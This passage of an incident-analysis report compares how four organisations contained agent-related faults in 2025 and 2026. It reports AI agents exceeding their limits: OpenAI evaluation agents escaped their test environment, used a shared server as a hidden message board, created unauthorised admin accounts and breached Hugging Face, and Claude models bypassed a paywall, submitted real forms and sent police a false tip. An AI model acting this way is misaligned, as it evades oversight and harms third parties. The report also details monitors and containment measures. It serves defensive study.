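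The delay in telling customers is harder to defend. Asana's status page described the outage as maintenance, and the company notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after it found the fault. Until then, customers had little reason to check whether their agents had received another company's data. An agent could have saved that data in its memory, and the shutdown would not have removed it.

Asana later replaced the first version of the server. Asana says tokens for the new version work only with the MCP server, so a stolen token can't open the rest of its API. Some enterprise customers can also block particular agent programs from connecting, according to Asana's user guide. These changes would do more to limit the damage from a stolen token than to prevent a fault like the one in 2025.

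### OpenAI's first restart, in early July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI stopped the evaluations responsible on 20 July. Two weeks earlier, it had contained and restarted part of the same research environment. OpenAI's technical report describes both attempts.

The agents were taking tests of their ability to attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant each run to be separate, but many runs used the same package server, which supplied software, and logged in to it with the same credential. The agents began leaving one another messages on that server.

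On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. People who could act on the evidence therefore had it eight days before OpenAI cut anything off.

Heavy use by the agents crashed the server late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, along with programs that could run commands on the server. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential and blocked the weak points it knew about.

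The repair seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the server came online, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they set up a new message board.

The three failures showed only that OpenAI had closed certain routes. The rebuild also did not address the agents' behaviour. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the attack had been trained while its agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. That training may have taught the model to look for a new board, which would explain why agents set one up so soon after losing the first. If so, OpenAI needed to reset the model as well as the server.

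According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders didn't realise at the time that the agents had been communicating this way, or how much it mattered. The company appears to have repaired a hacked server without asking why its own agents had hacked it.

Material left in shared storage caused trouble again on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's stored files and used them to regain administrator access.

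### How Hugging Face and OpenAI contained the July attack

Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing where it came from. It announced the break-in on 16 July and said the attacker had stolen cloud and internal credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

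The companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had saved files, including Hugging Face credentials, from an outside storage account that the agents had used. When OpenAI passed on the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation. If OpenAI's team had deleted the agents' files instead of saving them, it might have taken longer to learn that its agents were responsible.

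Replacing credentials is a good first step for a victim because it works no matter who stole them. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services, code repositories and messaging platform. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines. At that speed, replacing only the first stolen credential would have achieved very little.

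Customers seem to have lost less than this level of access might suggest. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the agents opened five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to the tests they were trying to pass. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models or software. That doesn't prove there was none, but OpenAI's account supports Hugging Face's statement. The agents changed one private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached the live system.

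Hugging Face later published a reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) describes as extremely detailed. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the extract skybrian gives in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages one action every 22 seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 49 hours to read them all, so it isn't surprising that Hugging Face used AI to help.

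The safety controls of the first models Hugging Face tried blocked the analysis of malicious code and attack records, Axios reports, so the company switched to a GLM model. Vectra AI, a security company, points out that this kind of investigation requires sending real attack commands to the model. An operator that plans to use an AI investigator should check beforehand that it will accept such material, and have a second model ready.

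OpenAI's own containment grew over nine days.

| Date | What OpenAI cut |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The evaluation involved, called ExploitGym, outbound network access from the research environment, and the package server |
| By 23 July | Every job that used the same family of research models |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more saved version from the same family, which OpenAI had only just identified |

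On the first day, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began fully rebuilding the compromised machines, database and storage, whereas in early July it had replaced one server. This time it also withdrew the models and moved their saved versions to restricted storage.

The last row of the table shows why relying on a list of agents is risky. OpenAI had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but another version turned up six days later. Staff may have missed it because it was lightly used.

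### What OpenAI required before it resumed

OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Neither the attack nor the response interrupted its products, so the main loss of function was delayed research. OpenAI hasn't said how much the delay cost.

OpenAI restores models one workload at a time. Each workload has to run in a restricted environment, with limits on its network access and instructions, and with monitoring and review. Less risky cyber evaluations didn't return automatically when OpenAI allowed other work to resume. This process is stricter than the 7 July restart, which followed repairs to a single server.

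The safeguards will also add a continuing 20% to the overhead of some workloads, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Halts Major AI Training Due to Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The invented company's cost table omits this because it covers only the period before the agent regains full access. An operator that keeps extra checks after reconnection should include their overhead when comparing a quick, heavily monitored return with a longer shutdown.

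OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning during training and evaluations. It says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is encouraging and resembles the replay test in the October guidance. However, OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it made this assessment. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

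A new rule addresses that problem more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a system to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody responds to an alert. This seems a sensible default for research jobs, because a mistaken pause mostly delays an experiment. A company whose agent serves customers would lose more from each mistaken pause and might restrict the agent's tools instead.

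Outsiders checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's statement, copied in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Because the period under review began on the day the evaluations resumed, the review concentrated on the attack and mostly left out the decision not to stop the run in June, the quick rebuild in early July and the later return to training. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about those events.

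### Anthropic: a second, wider cut

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic says it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude models might have reached the real internet. The review found the three cases mentioned earlier, which happened in another company's test environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

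Anthropic stopped the evaluations on evidence that it had yet to confirm, which was probably easier because no customers were waiting.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what had returned by 31 August and under what conditions.

| Work that Anthropic paused | Position on 31 August | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Resumed | Stronger isolation, and a monitor that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
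| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Resumed | No internet access by default, a check of the environment before every evaluation, written limits and live monitoring |
| Riskier training environments | Mostly resumed after several weeks | A similar monitor, adjusted so that training doesn't reward models for evading it |
| The riskiest training environments | Some still paused | A manual review or an improved monitor |

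Two of the conditions for partners go beyond repairing the fault. Before an evaluation, the partner should have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. The partner should also confirm that a task is possible, because agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't complete as intended, and closing an open connection wouldn't remove that tendency.

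Anthropic had also dealt with a training fault in February, when it noticed one of its models learning to please a reviewer who didn't exist. It discarded three days of training and restarted from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. This is the model equivalent of restoring a verified baseline, and it worked because Anthropic could tell roughly when the problem had begun.

On 9 October, Anthropic extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations. The ban had previously covered only cyber and some other high-risk evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company had found models submitting real forms, exploiting a flaw in a university's server and obtaining public data without paying the required fee. In most cases, the model had met an obstacle and worked around it.

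The wider ban doesn't necessarily mean the controls Anthropic introduced in August had failed, because the best-known case, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, dates from 18 July, before the first pause. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, while checking a broader range of transcripts. The police had treated the tip as spam, but they objected strongly to the delay. A search limited to cyber evaluations would have missed the case, because the model was doing example tasks on ordinary web pages.

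One case occurred outside an evaluation, while an Anthropic researcher was using Claude for a statistics project. The model obtained a token for a state agency's dashboard and retrieved data that normally costs money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* identifies the state as Georgia. Banning internet access during evaluations wouldn't prevent this. For internal work, Anthropic relies on measures that detect and block such actions. It says these measures cover most uses of its leading models.

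The ban affects research because public tests of web search normally use the live internet. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic dropped some of these tests and moved others offline. Offline tests are safer, but researchers may learn less from them about how a model behaves on real websites, and that behavior is what went wrong here. Customers' access to the web through Claude doesn't appear to have changed.

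Anthropic will keep the ban on internet access until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It doesn't appear to have announced that it has restored access. Its new measures blocked every reported case in a test, but those cases were already known, and "reliably" leaves a lot of room for judgement. Outsiders could check the eventual decision more easily if Anthropic published a limit on missed incidents.

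An outside review may help clarify the earlier cyber cases. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview staff about confidential matters. The agreed access is much broader than what METR had at OpenAI, but it doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

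### Comparing the four cases

| | Salesloft Drift | Asana | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was shared | One application with many customers' tokens | One MCP server | OpenAI's package server and its credential, and exposed Hugging Face credentials | Live websites that other people use |
| When someone noticed | 20 August 2025 | 4 June 2025 | OpenAI had an alert on 27 June 2026, and Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July | 23 July 2026, with further cases by late September |
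| What the companies cut | Tokens, then all Salesloft links to Salesforce, then Drift | The whole server | Hugging Face replaced credentials, while OpenAI cut a server, then evaluations, networks and models | Cyber evaluations, then internet access in all internal evaluations |
| What stopped working | Data synchronisation and website chatbots | Agents' access to Asana through the server | Evaluations and some training at OpenAI | Evaluations, some training and live web tests |
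| What came before a return | Repairs that Mandiant had checked, and reconciled data | Asana's own repair, and a new connection by each customer | Minor repairs in early July, then separate conditions for each workload | New isolation and monitoring, with proof of reliability still needed for internet access |
| What had returned | The sales platform on 7 September, without Drift | The server on 17 June | Evaluations on 7 July, followed by a worse incident, and paused training after two weeks | Most paused work by 31 August, but no announced return of internet access |
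| What remains unclear | When the attackers lost access to Drift's environment | What the coding error was, and why the return took twelve days | The cost of the delay, and how outsiders would judge the restart decisions | How Anthropic will decide that its safeguards are reliable |

In three of the four cases, the first cut was too narrow. Salesloft first cut off one link, OpenAI one server and Anthropic one kind of evaluation. This is a reason to keep investigating after a narrow cut, but it doesn't show that narrow cuts usually fail, because when one works, the incident ends quickly and the company may never disclose it.

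Disclosure also hides cases in which companies isolated an agent unnecessarily. All four incidents here involved a real fault or real unauthorised actions, although the false-alarm rates of current monitors suggest that it is common for companies to isolate a healthy agent and lose work as a result. The incidents therefore can't show how often companies isolate too much, or how the harm from doing so compares with the harm from waiting.

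The outages also shouldn't be read as recommended waiting times. Asana's lasted twelve days and OpenAI's two weeks, but Asana was repairing a single feature while OpenAI was changing how it trains models. None of the companies has published an hourly loss, so an operator can't use these cases to fill in its own cost table. Two of the four cases also involve laboratories testing powerful models with some safeguards off, which is very different from running a customer support agent.

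The cases are better evidence about what can go wrong. Even if OpenAI's experience in July was unusual, it shows that a rebuilt system can block several escape attempts and still fail within two days. Hindsight may make the decision on 27 June look worse than it did at the time. Other on-call teams have probably seen strange activity in a test, let it run and had no trouble afterwards, but nobody publishes technical reports about those cases.
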